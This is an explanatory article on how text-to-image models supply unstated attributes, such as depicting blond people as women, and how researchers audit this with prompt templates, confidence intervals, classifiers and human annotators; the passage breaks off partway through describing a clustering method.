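# Unstated Attributes in AI-Generated Images: How Correlations Such as "Blond Means Woman" Are Found and Measured

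## What it means for an image to show something the prompt did not state

A text-to-image model generates an image from a written description, called the prompt. The first modern example, from 2015, produced images 32 pixels wide. DALL-E in 2021 and Stable Diffusion in 2022 made the technology famous, and the leading systems of 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, produce images that can pass for photographs.

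Prompts are short and pictures are full of detail. "A photo of a blond person" fixes a hair colour and leaves out the person's gender, age and clothes, yet the finished picture has to show something for each of them. A feature of the image that the prompt neither states nor implies is an unstated attribute, and models often fill in such attributes the same way time after time. If nearly every request for a blond person yields a woman, the regularity does not come from the meaning of "blond". It comes from the training data or from some other part of the system, and the name for such a link is a spurious correlation. (Gender here always means perceived gender, the one a labeller assigns from appearance. A generated person has no other.)

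Text can leave out details that some pictures have to show. Hutchinson, Baldridge and Prabhakaran (2022) point out in *Underspecification in Scene Description-to-Depiction Tasks* that English grammar lets a writer mention a boss or a neighbour without giving a gender. An illustrator can avoid indicating gender by drawing a stick figure or a person facing away, but a photographic portrait has to indicate one.

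### How a prompt and a seed become an image

Most text-to-image models are diffusion models. To train one, engineers add random noise to each image in a very large captioned collection and have a neural network predict that noise. An image z₀ becomes a noisy version z_t = α_t·z₀ + σ_t·ε, where ε is the noise and α_t and σ_t set how much of the image survives at step t. The network receives z_t, the step number and the caption. Once it can predict the noise, software can subtract that noise from the image.

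To generate an image, the software runs the process backwards, starting from pure random noise. At each step the network uses the prompt to predict what to remove, and after a few dozen steps a picture remains. *Attend-and-Excite* (2023) explains that in Stable Diffusion, a text encoder first turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which "cross-attention" layers feed into the network at each step. The network works on a compressed code of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (2021) introduced this design and used compression mainly to save computing time.

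The seed is the number that fixes the starting noise. The same prompt, seed and settings should produce the same picture, while changing only the seed produces a different one. Some of the differences don't come from the prompt. *Blending Concepts with Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2025) reports that the starting noise strongly influences colour palette and pose whatever the prompt is about.

Unstated details seem to be settled gradually as an image is generated, coarse ones first. In *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026) trained a language model to answer questions about the final image from the internal activity of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium partway through its 28 steps. For the prompt "capital letter a", for example, the question was what colour the letter would be. Across 3,000 questions about details missing from the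 prompts, accuracy on layout, lighting and viewpoint changed little after step 6, while accuracy on clothing and hair, colours and textures rose a good deal between step 6 and step 21. The evidence is better for the early details than for the late ones, because a right answer at step 6 shows that the information is already there, but a wrong answer may only mean that the language model failed to detect it.

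Unstated attributes can also come from how a generator processes the prompt before the image network runs. Some newer generators use a large language model to read the prompt, and give that model standing instructions, called a system prompt, on how to interpret and expand it. *Aligned but Stereotypical?* (2025) compared the encoded text with and without the default instructions and found weaker gender associations without them. A user who types "a blond person" into such a system may not know what description the image network received.

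### Why one image settles nothing

A picture of a woman is a perfectly good response to "a blond person", and so is a picture of a man. Any fault lies in how often each appears. Run one prompt with a thousand seeds and the result is a thousand draws from a probability distribution over images, written p_gen(x|y), where y is the prompt and x an image. Nam, Mo and colleagues (2022), in *Breaking the Spurious Causality of Conditional Generation via Fairness Intervention*, define from it the quantity that matters here:

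p_gen(a|y) = ∫ 1[a = a(x)] p_gen(x|y) dx

The bracket equals 1 when image x shows attribute a and 0 when it doesn't. The integral adds up the probabilities of all the images the generator could produce for y that show a. The result, p_gen(a|y), is the share of images for prompt y that show attribute a. Nobody can calculate the integral directly, so researchers estimate it by generating images, labelling them and counting those that show a. If 93 of 100 images show a woman, the estimate is 0.93.

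How often an unstated attribute appears depends on the model as much as on the prompt's wording. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), one commercial generator produced overwhelmingly women and another overwhelmingly men from the same four neutral prompts (prompts that do not specify the attribute being measured).

A new random seed does not guarantee a noticeably different image. Kwon, Lee and Choi (2026) report in *Breaking the Lock-in* that recent models often return overly similar images for a fixed prompt. They trace this to the average of the network's internal features over the whole picture, which converges early across seeds and limits how much the images can differ afterward. By contrast, Hutchinson and colleagues had proposed a design goal called "Ambiguity In, Diversity Out", under which the set of images should cover the possibilities a prompt leaves open.

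### Blond faces in CelebA

Nam and colleagues measured the correlation between "blond" and "woman" in generated images. They trained BigGAN, a generative adversarial network (GAN), on CelebA, a collection of 162,770 photographs of celebrities' faces annotated for 40 attributes. A GAN pairs a generator, which makes images from random numbers, with a second network that learns to distinguish those images from real ones. Training the two against each other improves both. The BigGAN generator also took a label as input, either "blond" or "not blond".

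They then had the image generator produce blond faces and used an attribute classifier, a model that assigns a label such as "male" to an image, to count how many faces received each label.

| Share of blond faces | CelebA, by annotation | CelebA, by classifier | Generated, by classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 5.72% | 5.85% | 3.97% |
| With eyeglasses | 1.66% | 1.85% | 0.88% |
| Without lipstick | 18.78% | 17.61% | 11.04% |

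The two right-hand columns are the fair comparison because the same classifier produced both. Men's already small share fell by about a third, and the share of people with glasses fell by more than half. But most of the imbalance was already in the photographs. About 94 of every 100 blond celebrities in CelebA are women, and the generator raised that to 96.

The size of the extra two points is uncertain. The paper reports the 3.97% without a margin of error, and the classifier was right on 86.11% of blond men and 97.18% of blond women. Because men are only one face in twenty, mistakes in either direction could affect the result. All three attributes moved the same way, which lends some support, although they overlap (most men wear no lipstick). A cleaner test used a toy collection of coloured handwritten digits in which 20% of the images broke the usual link between digit and colour. The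 classifier made no errors there, and only 0.16% of the generated digits broke the link.

In a third data set, of bird photographs, the conclusion reverses depending on the baseline. According to the annotations, 5.03% of the waterbirds appear against land. The classifier put that share at 8.72% in the photographs and 5.52% in generated images. The generator therefore slightly overproduced waterbirds on land relative to the annotations, but fell well short of the classifier's own count for the photographs.

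These results don't measure a text-to-image model, because the system was a class-conditional GAN that took a label with two possible values instead of a sentence and was trained only on celebrity portraits. *Discovering and Mitigating Visual Biases through Keyword Explanation* (Kim, Mo and colleagues, 2023) does discuss text-to-image models and mentions that one given "blond" "may produce only female images", but only to illustrate a definition. Its experiments with Stable Diffusion used prompts about occupations and ethnic groups, and they found links between nurses and women, construction workers and men, and maids and Asian people. How strongly a text-to-image model links blond hair to women has to be measured on that model.

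### "Spurious causality"

In CelebA, blond hair and being a woman occur together because of who becomes a celebrity and how celebrities style themselves, not because hair color determines gender. In the generator, however, an experimenter can hold the random input fixed, switch the label from "not blond" to "blond", and see what else changes in the face. Over many such pairs, the balance of men and women shifts. Only the label differed, so by the ordinary standard of a controlled experiment, the label caused the shift.

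Nam and colleagues call this the "spurious causality of conditional generation". The prompt does cause the generator to add the unstated attribute, but no such causal link exists in people. They consider this worse than the spurious correlations that a classifier picks up, because users of a generator see the effect of their own input and may conclude that being blond naturally goes with being female. That argument seems reasonable, but their experiments counted faces and did not test anyone's beliefs.

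The practical harm comes from stereotyped depictions and from the use of generated images as training data. Hutchinson and colleagues warn that stereotyped depictions can cause offence and representational harm, meaning damage done by how a group is portrayed. They expect this harm to fall hardest on groups with a history of being stereotyped. Kim and colleagues illustrate the risk for training data with a classifier trained on real CelebA photographs to recognise blond hair. It was right on 86.0% of blond faces overall, but on 38.2% of those their method tied to the keyword "man". A synthetic training set with an even smaller share of blond men would presumably widen this gap.

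### What a prompt entails, makes likely or leaves open

Calling a correlation spurious presupposes that the prompt left the attribute open, and people can disagree about that.

A prompt can entail things it does not name. "A monkey cutting a cake", an example from Hutchinson and colleagues, requires some cutting instrument, and "a wedding" requires at least two people. It is harder to decide how much detail the prompt entails. The cutting instrument need not be a steel knife, and the couple need not be a man and a woman. In ordinary English, the noun "a blonde" usually means a woman, so images of women are consistent with the prompt "a blonde on a beach", but "a person with blond hair on a beach" does not imply a gender.

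Other unstated details are only likely. Hardly anyone writes "a clothed man", because users expect people in pictures to be clothed unless the prompt says otherwise, and a model that dresses everybody meets that expectation. "A man counting money in a car" is harder, since the look of the banknotes and the side of the steering wheel depend on which country one has in mind. "A nurse" is harder still. Most nurses are women, so a woman is the better guess for any single picture, but it doesn't follow that every picture should show a woman. A model that always made the likelier guess would never show a male nurse.

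An image can also show attributes that the prompt leaves open. In 2022 Hutchinson and colleagues predicted that "a boss addressing workers" might produce a masculine boss, because a model given too little detail would probably fall back on correlations in its training data. Current models still do something similar. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked four of them for a bride in a wedding dress next to her groom at an open-air ceremony, with no mention of race, and all four returned a white couple. The dress may hint at a Western ceremony, which might justify showing white couples more often, but not every time, because people of every race marry in such dresses.

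Across the 1,831 scenes in that benchmark, Qwen-Image's images for neutral prompts showed the stereotyped attribute 52% of the time and its opposite 5% of the time. The 52% is not a general rate, because Dai and colleagues started from 4,705 candidate scenes, about a third of which leaned towards the stereotype, and deliberately kept those with a lean. They also checked the prompts they had written to be neutral by showing them one at a time to four language models, which labelled between 74% and 89% of them as neutral.

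Image models often keep producing a default attribute even when the prompt asks for a different one. Qwen-Image produced a man for "a mover helping with relocation", and still produced a man in every sampled image when the prompt asked for a woman mover. In scenes where all three neutral images showed the stereotype, explicit requests for the stereotype succeeded 97% of the time, compared with 54% for requests for its opposite. Because the prompt states the attribute, this is a failure to follow the prompt. But the failure grows with the strength of the default, which suggests that the two are connected.

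### Which links count as bias, and in which direction they run

*TIBET* (Chinchure, Shukla and colleagues, 2023), a method for measuring bias in text-to-image models, separates societal biases from incidental correlations. For example, models often depict a computer programmer as a man with glasses. The gender is a societal bias because it repeats a harmful belief about who does the job, while the glasses are an incidental correlation that comes from the world or the training images and doesn't obviously harm anyone. *TIBET* measures both, because even a harmless correlation, such as glasses on every programmer, makes the images less varied.

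It is not always clear which unstated attributes are incidental. Kim and colleagues found that Stable Diffusion associated nurses with stethoscopes, construction workers with hats and Native Americans with feathers. A stethoscope on a nurse seems harmless, but putting feathers on every Native American repeats an old stereotype, and it should not be classed as incidental just because a feather is an object. The classification depends on what the link implies about a group of people, which takes human judgement to decide.

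The survey *Gender Bias Evaluation in Text-to-image Generation* (Wu, Nakashima and Garcia, 2024) distinguishes two directions of bias. Context-to-gender bias is present when a gender-neutral prompt does not produce women and men with equal probability, for example when "blond person" yields women or "software developer" yields men. Other researchers use population figures as the baseline instead of equal probability. Gender-to-context bias is present when a gendered word in the prompt significantly changes the rest of the picture, such as the objects or the background.

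Clothing gives the clearest examples of gender-to-context bias. The survey reports that several models tend to put women in skirts and men in suits. According to *Auditing Gender Presentation Differences in Text-to-Image Models* (2023), Stable Diffusion and another early model, CogView2, had trouble producing a woman in a tie even when the prompt mentioned the tie. *Stable Diffusion Exposed* (2023) went beyond clothing and examined whether the contents of image regions that the prompt does not guide vary with the gender in the prompt.

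For hair colour, the two directions involve different quantities. Context-to-gender bias concerns p_gen(woman | "blond person"), the share of women among images of blond people. Gender-to-context bias concerns p_gen(blond | "woman") and how it compares with p_gen(blond | "man"). The first can be close to 1 while most generated women have dark hair, so a figure for one direction does not determine the other.

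### Models that look at the images

Counting attributes requires labels, and researchers studying thousands of images usually get them from other models. A captioning model writes a short description of an image, such as "a woman smiling at the camera". The researcher doesn't have to decide in advance what to look for, but the caption may leave out the attribute of interest.

A visual question answering (VQA) model takes an image and a written question and returns an answer. Chinchure and colleagues asked one such model, MiniGPT-v2, "What is the gender of the person?" This method identifies an attribute only if someone thought to ask about it.

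CLIP scores how well a text and an image match by converting each into a list of numbers and measuring how close the two lists are. To label perceived gender, researchers compare an image with sentences such as "a photo of a woman" and "a photo of a man" and keep whichever scores higher. Kim and colleagues caution that captioning models and CLIP may themselves be biased. CLIP is also the text encoder inside Stable Diffusion, so the same learned association could bias both the image and its label.

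## Writing the prompts and deciding how many images to generate

An audit of an image generator starts with choosing the prompts and how many images to generate for each. The wording of the prompts determines which correlations the audit can detect, and generating more images lets it establish smaller differences.

### Prompt designs

The shortest prompts are neutral ones such as "a person", which show what a model produces by default. *Social Biases through the Text-to-Image Generation Lens* (Naik and Nushi, 2023) examined 50 images that each of two early models generated from the prompt "person". Men appeared in 70% of DALL-E 2's images and women in 66% of Stable Diffusion's. Such defaults reveal little about any particular correlation, because a model could show equal numbers of men and women for "a person" and still make nearly every blond person a woman.

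To test a particular correlation, most researchers use a template, a fixed sentence with one slot, such as "a photo of a [profession]". Of the 22 evaluations that Wu and colleagues list in their survey, 15 use templates. Only the slot changes, so differences between the results must come from the slot or from chance. The fixed words also affect the images. Naik and Nushi got better faces from DALL-E 2 with "a portrait of a" and from Stable Diffusion with "a photo of a", so they used a different opening for each model. Some of the difference between the two models may therefore come from the wording.

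A counterfactual prompt is a copy of another prompt with one attribute changed or added, for example "woman" in place of "person". *Stable Diffusion Exposed* applied such changes to free-form sentences instead of templates. Changing only one attribute is difficult. Naik and Nushi considered using adjectives such as "Ethiopian" to compare countries, but the images contained many flags, so they wrote "in Ethiopia" instead. In their tests, 24% of Stable Diffusion's images for "a female police officer" still showed men. An audit of hair colour should therefore check that the people in the "black hair" images have black hair.

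Prompts about everyday scenes cover a much wider range of subjects. For *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) wrote 3,217 prompts from 1,405 activities, 737 places, 500 objects and 575 occupations. The activities came from American crowdworkers' descriptions of what they had recently been doing. A list that long can reveal links that a list of occupations would miss, but it is hard to proofread. One group of prompts that were meant to be gender-neutral contained the word "son" and produced almost only men.

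Captions and real user prompts come closest to how people write. Some researchers take captions from photo collections such as MS-COCO, and others use DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts that people typed into Stable Diffusion. These sentences differ from one another in many ways, so it is hard to tell which word caused a result. Many also mention a man or a woman, so the auditor has to remove or replace those words first.

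A language model can write prompts too, but its choice of subjects may be skewed. *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search* (Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues, 2025) compared two sets of occupation prompts on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Men appeared in 53% of the images for a list compiled by people and in 69% for a list from a language model, probably because the language model favoured jobs associated with men. According to the paper, the human list came out nearly even only because it mixed jobs that produce mostly men with jobs that produce mostly women. An audit should therefore give the share for each prompt as well as the overall figure.

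### Neutral words that carry a cue

A prompt can avoid every gendered word and still push the image towards one gender. Plitsis and colleagues built a search for such prompts. A language model writes the prompt one word at a time, while a small classifier reads the image network's internal activity and estimates how likely the picture is to show, say, a man. The search keeps the wordings that maximise

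log P(s) + λ · log(average P(man | s))

where P(s) measures how natural the prompt s is, the average runs over several images, and λ sets how much weight the predicted gender gets.

Adding "with intense focus" to "scientist" raised men's share from 65% to 95%. For "artist", "focusing intently" raised it from 58% to 79%, while "ethereally beautiful" produced 84% women. These are extreme cases because the search was designed to find them, and an ordinary phrase may shift the result far less. The screening for gendered words was also imperfect, since one of the published examples describes a doctor committed to "her patient's well-being".

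Even the word for the person can matter. In *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, GPT Image 1.5 produced 99.2% men for "a human being", 63.7% for "a person" and 27.5% for "someone". An auditor who tried only one of these could have reported an extreme male default, a mild one or a female one. Girrbach and colleagues, by contrast, rotated "a person", "an individual", "someone", "a friend" and "a colleague" through all their prompts and found only slight differences on average. The two findings are compatible because the models were different, most of Girrbach and colleagues' longer prompts gave the models more detail, and an average over thousands of prompts can hide large shifts in a few.

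One wording is therefore not enough, and Gupta and Brown (2026) recommend at least three to five in *Newer Is Not Fairer*. The effect of rewording is also hard to predict from another model's results. *When Cars Have Stereotypes* (2025), which studies how demographic words in a prompt change objects such as cars and sofas, reworded its prompts for three models and found that the size and direction of the change could vary between them.

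The spelling "blonde" in a prompt may suggest a woman even when it is an adjective. "Grey hair" suggests an older person, so any change in the gender of the people shown might come from age rather than hair colour.

### An invented audit of hair colour

The figures in this table are invented. In this example, an auditor generated 200 images for each prompt, and every image showed one person whose perceived gender was clear.

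| Prompt (invented data) | Women | Share | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a photo of a person with blond hair" | 180 of 200 | 90% | 85.1% to 93.4% |
| "a photo of a person with black hair" | 90 of 200 | 45% | 38.3% to 51.9% |
| "a photo of a person with brown hair" | 110 of 200 | 55% | 48.1% to 61.7% |
| "a photo of a person with grey hair" | 60 of 200 | 30% | 24.1% to 36.7% |
| "a photo of a person" | 100 of 200 | 50% | 43.1% to 56.9% |

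The four hair prompts differ only in the colour. The last prompt, "a photo of a person", doesn't mention hair, and mentioning hair might itself affect the gender of the person shown. Comparing blond with black therefore isolates the effect of colour better than comparing blond with the last prompt.

Another 200 seeds would give slightly different counts. The Wilson interval expresses that uncertainty as a range of true shares that fit the count reasonably well. With p as the observed share, n as the number of images and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

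[p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

For blond hair, p is 0.9 and n is 200, which gives an interval of 85.1% to 93.4%. If an auditor repeated the audit many times, about 95% of such intervals would contain the true share.

The simpler textbook formula, p ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n), gives almost the same answer here but fails at the extremes. If all 200 images showed women, it would return 100% to 100%, as if no doubt remained. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against error bars of this kind for tests with fewer than a few hundred data points. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, which justifies treating an average as if it followed a bell curve.)

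Even if no man appears in the images, a finite sample cannot establish that the model never shows a blond man. If men's true share is q, the probability of n images without a man is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for q gives roughly 3/n, a shortcut known as the rule of three. Men's true share could still be about 1.5% after 200 images without a man, and about 6% after 48.

The right number of images depends on the smallest difference that matters. Near a share of 50%, the 95% interval extends about 20 points either way with 20 images, 13 with 50 and 7 with 200. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many images. In the invented data, blond stands out clearly, but the difference between black and brown is less certain. Their intervals overlap, yet the 95% interval for the ten-point difference between them runs from just above zero to just under 20 points. With six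 pairs of colours to compare, one borderline result like that could well be due to chance.

### Images from one wording are not independent evidence about all wordings

All 200 blond images in the table come from one prompt. They measure the share for that prompt quite precisely, but they are only one example of how the model responds to requests for blond people in general.

Suppose the auditor had instead used five wordings with 40 images each and found 40, 39, 38, 35 and 28 women (these counts are also invented). The total is still 180 of 200, and a Wilson interval that ignored the wordings would still run from 85.1% to 93.4%. But the share of women ranges from 70% to 100% across the wordings, so five other wordings could easily have given a different average.

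A better interval comes from resampling whole prompts, a method known as the cluster bootstrap:

1. Draw five wordings at random from the five, allowing repeats, so that some come up twice and others not at all.
2. Take all 40 images for each wording drawn and calculate the overall share of women.
3. Repeat this several thousand times and keep the middle 95% of the results.

For these counts, the interval runs from about 80% to 98%, more than twice as wide as before. With only five wordings, the method is rough and tends to give intervals that are too narrow, so this one should probably be even wider.

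The variance of the average shows why more images don't solve the problem. With k wordings and m images for each, it is approximately

τ²/k + v/(k·m)

where τ² is the variance of the true shares between wordings and v is the average of p(1 − p) within a wording. Extra images for the same wordings shrink only the second term. In the example, five wordings with 40 images each give a standard error of about 5.4 points. The same 200 images spread over 25 equally varied wordings would bring it down to about 3.

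Researchers who test language models face the same problem when they sample several answers to one question. Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) set out the statistics for it. *evalci* (2026), a software library for such calculations, cites Miller's finding that standard errors can be over three times as large as the usual ones when they account for repeated sampling.

Gupta and Brown's error bars leave out the variation between wordings. They generated 100 images per occupation and model, 20 for each of five wordings, and report a margin of error of about 9.8 points, which is correct only if all 100 images are independent. They also measured how much men's share varied between wordings, and the average standard deviation rose from 9.6 points in Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 in Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. Some of that spread is due to chance. With 20 images per wording, chance alone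 produces a standard deviation of about 10 points when the true share is between 50% and 75%, though much less near 0% or 100%. Their conclusion that newer models are more sensitive to phrasing may be right, but confirming it would take more images per wording.

Using the same seeds for every hair colour makes the comparison cleaner, because each blond image then has a black-haired counterpart that started from the same noise. Any resampling in the analysis should keep those pairs together.

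### Refusals and unusable images

Some generated images have to be left out of the count. In *Do Existing Testing Tools Really Uncover Gender Bias in Text-to-Image Models?*, Lyu, Yang and colleagues (2025) generated 6,000 images with three models and had two people label each one. On average, 12.48% were unusable because they showed no person, several people or no clear face, even though every prompt asked for "one real person".

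Discarding such images creates a bias only if it removes men and women at different rates. Suppose a generator produces 100 men and 100 women, but the faces of 20 men and only 5 women are hidden. Women then make up 54% of the usable images.

Filtering out bad images automatically can distort the results more than leaving them in. One method that Lyu and colleagues tested kept an image only when CLIP's higher gender score was at least 90%. It discarded 80.9% of the clear images. Although it correctly labelled 98.2% of the clear images it kept, it overstated the bias of one model, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, by 26.95%, which moved it from the least biased of the three models to the second most biased.

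Small samples probably explain part of the error. The bias score averages the absolute gap between men and women over all prompts, and the filter left only three or four of the 20 images for a typical prompt. A generator equally likely to produce a man or a woman would score 0.375 on average with four images per prompt and 0.18 with 20, because chance produces larger proportional gaps in small samples.

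Auditors also disagree about how to count images of several people. Girrbach and colleagues drop an image that shows both a man and a woman but keep one that shows two women. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* counts only the largest face. The filter that Lyu and colleagues recommend drops an image if the second-largest person takes up more than half as much area as the largest. An image of a man and a woman could therefore count as a man, as a woman or not at all, so the auditor should choose the rule before seeing any results.

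Gupta and Brown report a face in all 8,100 of their images, which is surprising because Lyu and colleagues tested two of the same models. Gupta and Brown ran their labelling software, DeepFace, with a setting that makes it return a gender even when it finds no face, so some of their labels may describe images with no visible face.

Some prompts have to be excluded entirely. Girrbach and colleagues excluded a prompt for any model that produced fewer than 100 usable images out of 200. Removing these prompts and the unusable images cut their collection from 3,217,000 images to 2,293,295. Of the 500 object prompts, 476 remained for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large but only 395 for Flux, so a fair comparison between models should use only the prompts kept for both. Naik and Nushi dropped "a garbage collector", which mostly produced containers, and prompts whose images hid the face behind equipment,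 such as a photographer's camera, so their results don't cover those jobs.

Refusals are common in commercial services and need the same care. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* describes earlier tests in which ChatGPT-4o generated violent images of men more readily than comparable images of women. When a prompt is close to what the service refuses, a shortage of women may come from the safety filter rather than the image network, and an auditor who retries until an image arrives will not notice.

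Auditors can calculate the worst cases for missing images. Suppose the 200 blond images in the invented audit had taken 230 requests, with 30 refusals or unusable pictures. Women make up 90% of the usable images. Their share would be 78% if all 30 missing images had shown men and 91% if all had shown women. Publishing that range lets readers see how much the missing images could change the result.

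### What to fix and record

Someone else can repeat an audit only if the auditor keeps a full record of each request:

- the exact model version, the service that ran it and the date
- the prompt as sent, including any prefix or "negative prompt" (a list of things the image should not contain)
- the seed, or a note that the service does not allow one
- the image size, number of steps and guidance scale
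- every refusal, error and retry, and the number of images with no person, several people or no clear face
- any rewritten prompt that the service returns

The guidance scale, w, controls how strongly the prompt steers the image. At each step the network predicts the noise once with the prompt and once with an empty prompt, and the software combines the two as (1 + w)·ε(prompt) − w·ε(empty). A higher w usually makes images follow the prompt more closely and vary less, which could change the proportion of men and women in the images.

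Comparing models fairly is hard because the best settings differ between them. Girrbach and colleagues used each developer's recommended guidance scale and added "a high-quality picture of" to the prompts for the Stable Diffusion models only. Gupta and Brown used the same guidance scale and an image size of 512 × 512 pixels for all four of their models. Using the same settings may not be fair either, because SDXL, which produced the largest share of men in their results, was built for 1024 × 1024 images. Running a small part of the audit with both approaches would show whether the choice matters.

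Commercial services allow less control. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* used the versions available on 28 January 2026, with default settings and no fixed seeds, and generated 400 images per prompt and model. Nobody can reproduce those exact images, and the companies may have changed the models since, so different numbers in a later audit would not show that the first one was wrong.

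## Labelling gender, skin tone and other attributes in the images

Researchers mostly use software to label generated images. Of the 22 evaluations that Wu and colleagues list in their survey, only two relied on people to label the images. A label counts as correct here if it matches what most people would see in the picture.

### Face classifiers and CLIP

Software finds and crops the face in an image, a neural network called a face classifier assigns a probability to each category, and the most probable category becomes the label. Two common tools are FairFace, which its developers trained on photographs balanced by race, gender and age, and DeepFace, an open-source library. CLIP needs no training for the task because it can compare an image with any written description.

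Two recent papers measured the accuracy of such tools on generated images. *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation* (2026) used 1,832 faces from prompts such as "a group of three Black women", so the prompt supplied the correct label for every face. In *BiasIG*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) had ten annotators label 1,000 generated images and also tested two VQA models, BLIP-2 and InternVL.

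| Labeller | Test images | Gender correct | Race correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Faces from explicit prompts | 99.7% | 95.7% |
| DeepFace | Faces from explicit prompts | 92.7% | 87.7% |
| CLIP | Faces from explicit prompts | 99.9% | 95.3% |
| CLIP | Images labelled by annotators | 87.2% | 71.4% |
| BLIP-2 | Images labelled by annotators | 97.4% | 77.1% |
| InternVL | Images labelled by annotators | 100% | 74.3% |
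| InternVL, after extra training | Images labelled by annotators | 100% | 98.6% |

CLIP mislabelled the gender of one face in a thousand in the first test and about one image in eight in the second. Differences between the images probably explain much of this gap. A generator told to draw a woman tends to draw one whose gender is obvious, and the first test used only cropped faces. On real photographs, *DALL-EVAL* (Cho, Zala and Bansal) measured an accuracy of 66% for one version of CLIP and 82% for BLIP-2. A classifier's accuracy on one set of images is therefore a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

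Gupta and Brown labelled 8,100 images with DeepFace. To check the labels, one of them looked at 50 of the images and agreed with the software on 48, or 96% (95% Wilson interval 86.5% to 98.9%). They argue that no plausible error rate could turn an even split into the 76.4% men they found, and that seems right. But the check covered less than one image per combination of occupation and model, so it can't support the figure for any single occupation.

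Face classifiers fail when the face is hidden or the picture contains several faces. Luo and colleagues excluded these classifiers from their comparison, saying that they confuse the main subject with people in the background, but report no test of this. CLIP can score the whole picture, but then clothes and surroundings can affect the score. *Bias Begets Bias* (2024) reports that CLIP places the word "nurse" closer to "female nurse" (a similarity of 0.973) than to "male nurse" (0.951), and "firefighter" closer to "male firefighter" (0.971) than to "female firefighter" (0.919). A uniform might likewise push an uncertain label toward the gender CLIP associates with the job. The similarity figures compare only texts, so they don't show how often this happens with images.

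### Models that answer questions

A VQA model can label almost anything. Cho and colleagues asked BLIP-2 whether the person "looks like a male or a female", and then whether the person was wearing items such as a suit or jeans. BLIP-2 was right about clothing 92% of the time, compared with 79% for a method that used CLIP. Age is harder to label. In the test by Luo and colleagues, BLIP-2 chose the correct age group out of three for 69.6% of images, while CLIP did so for 37.9%. InternVL reached 82.1%, which rose to 95.2% after further training on 195,028 photographs from FairFace.

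These models are least reliable when the picture is ambiguous. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) made four vision-language models choose "male" or "female" for over 800 generated pictures of workers with no visible sign of gender, such as faceless figures and people in full protective gear. The models labelled every firefighter male, but also 88% to 97% of the hairdressers, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Of the 15 occupations, the models consistently labelled only makeup artists female.

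Such a picture has no correct answer, so the experiment measures the models' default guess rather than their accuracy. The default still matters for an audit, because if a generator shows some blond people from behind, a labeller that guesses "man" by default will count them as men even though no viewer could tell.

The wording of the question changes the outcome. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues asked the same models to describe what the person was doing, three of the four almost always avoided mentioning gender. By contrast, *Stable Bias*, by Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues, ran an older captioning model over generated portraits and found a gendered word in 97.66% of its captions. A researcher who counts "man" and "woman" in captions could therefore see a large change from one year to the next because the captioning model changed, even if the image generator stayed the same.

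Offering a third answer helps, but some models choose it more often than others. Dai and colleagues asked two models which of two opposing attributes an image showed, with "neither" as an option. On the images from neutral prompts, GPT-5.4 answered "neither" 60% of the time and Qwen3-VL about 42%. The measured rate of stereotyped images was therefore 37.0% with GPT-5.4 and 52.5% with Qwen3-VL, even though the two gave opposite answers for only 0.8% of images.

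Judgements that go beyond visible features are even less reliable. Dai and colleagues had twelve people and two models rate how strongly images showed a stereotype. The models' ratings correlated with the human average at 0.84 for stereotypes about race, gender, profession and age, but only at 0.51 and 0.60 for the remaining types, which included religion, nationality and disability. One image showed a woman in a home office with hunting trophies on the wall. Both models rated it 4 out of 5 for the stereotype that hunters are men, apparently because of the trophies, while the human average was 0.42.

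The evidence is better for plain visual features. *Which private attributes do VLMs agree on and predict well?* (2026) lists gender, age group and hair colour among the attributes on which vision-language models strongly agree. In *When Cars Have Stereotypes*, a human checker found that 7.7% of a model's labels for objects were wrong, mostly in borderline cases such as whether a logo counts as text. A different labelling model produced much the same pattern of bias, with correlations between 0.77 and 0.97. But agreement between models is weaker evidence than agreement with people, because models that learned from similar data can make the same mistake.

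### Human annotators

Human annotators are slow and expensive, so most auditors label images with software and use people to check the results. For *VEAT Quantifies Implicit Associations in Text-to-Video Generator Sora* (2026), three annotators judged whether each generated video showed a recognisable person, then gave the person's perceived gender and race, with "Other" and "Can't answer" among the options. The majority answer became the label.

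The percentage of images on which annotators agree can flatter them. Suppose two annotators each label 90% of a set of images "woman". If both were answering at random, they would still agree on 82% of the images (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa allows for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If the two annotators agree on 96% of images, kappa is 0.78. If the set had equal numbers of women and men, the same agreement would give a kappa of 0.92. Krippendorff's alpha also corrects for chance agreement, and it can handle more than two annotators and ratings on a scale. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the level expected by chance.

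Agreement between raters depends on the question. Dai and colleagues reported an alpha among twelve raters of 0.65 for gender stereotypes, 0.60 for race and 0.37 for disability. They had excluded a thirteenth rater whose answers fitted poorly with the rest. They set the threshold for exclusion in advance, but removing a rater who disagrees with the others still raises the measured agreement.

Some of a race classifier's apparent error is disagreement among people about the right label, which more training can't remove. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labelled the people in a huge collection of web images, and its race classifier was right on 87.4% of test images. Two annotators then labelled 648 images for the study. The classifier's disagreements with the annotators involved much the same categories as the annotators' disagreements with each other.

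### Grouping images without fixed categories

Luccioni and colleagues wanted to avoid assigning gender or ethnicity to generated people at all. Their method works as follows:

1. Write 68 prompts of the form "Photo portrait of a [ethnicity] [gender] at work", combining 17 phrases for ethnicity (one of them left blank) with "man", "woman", "non-binary person" and "person".
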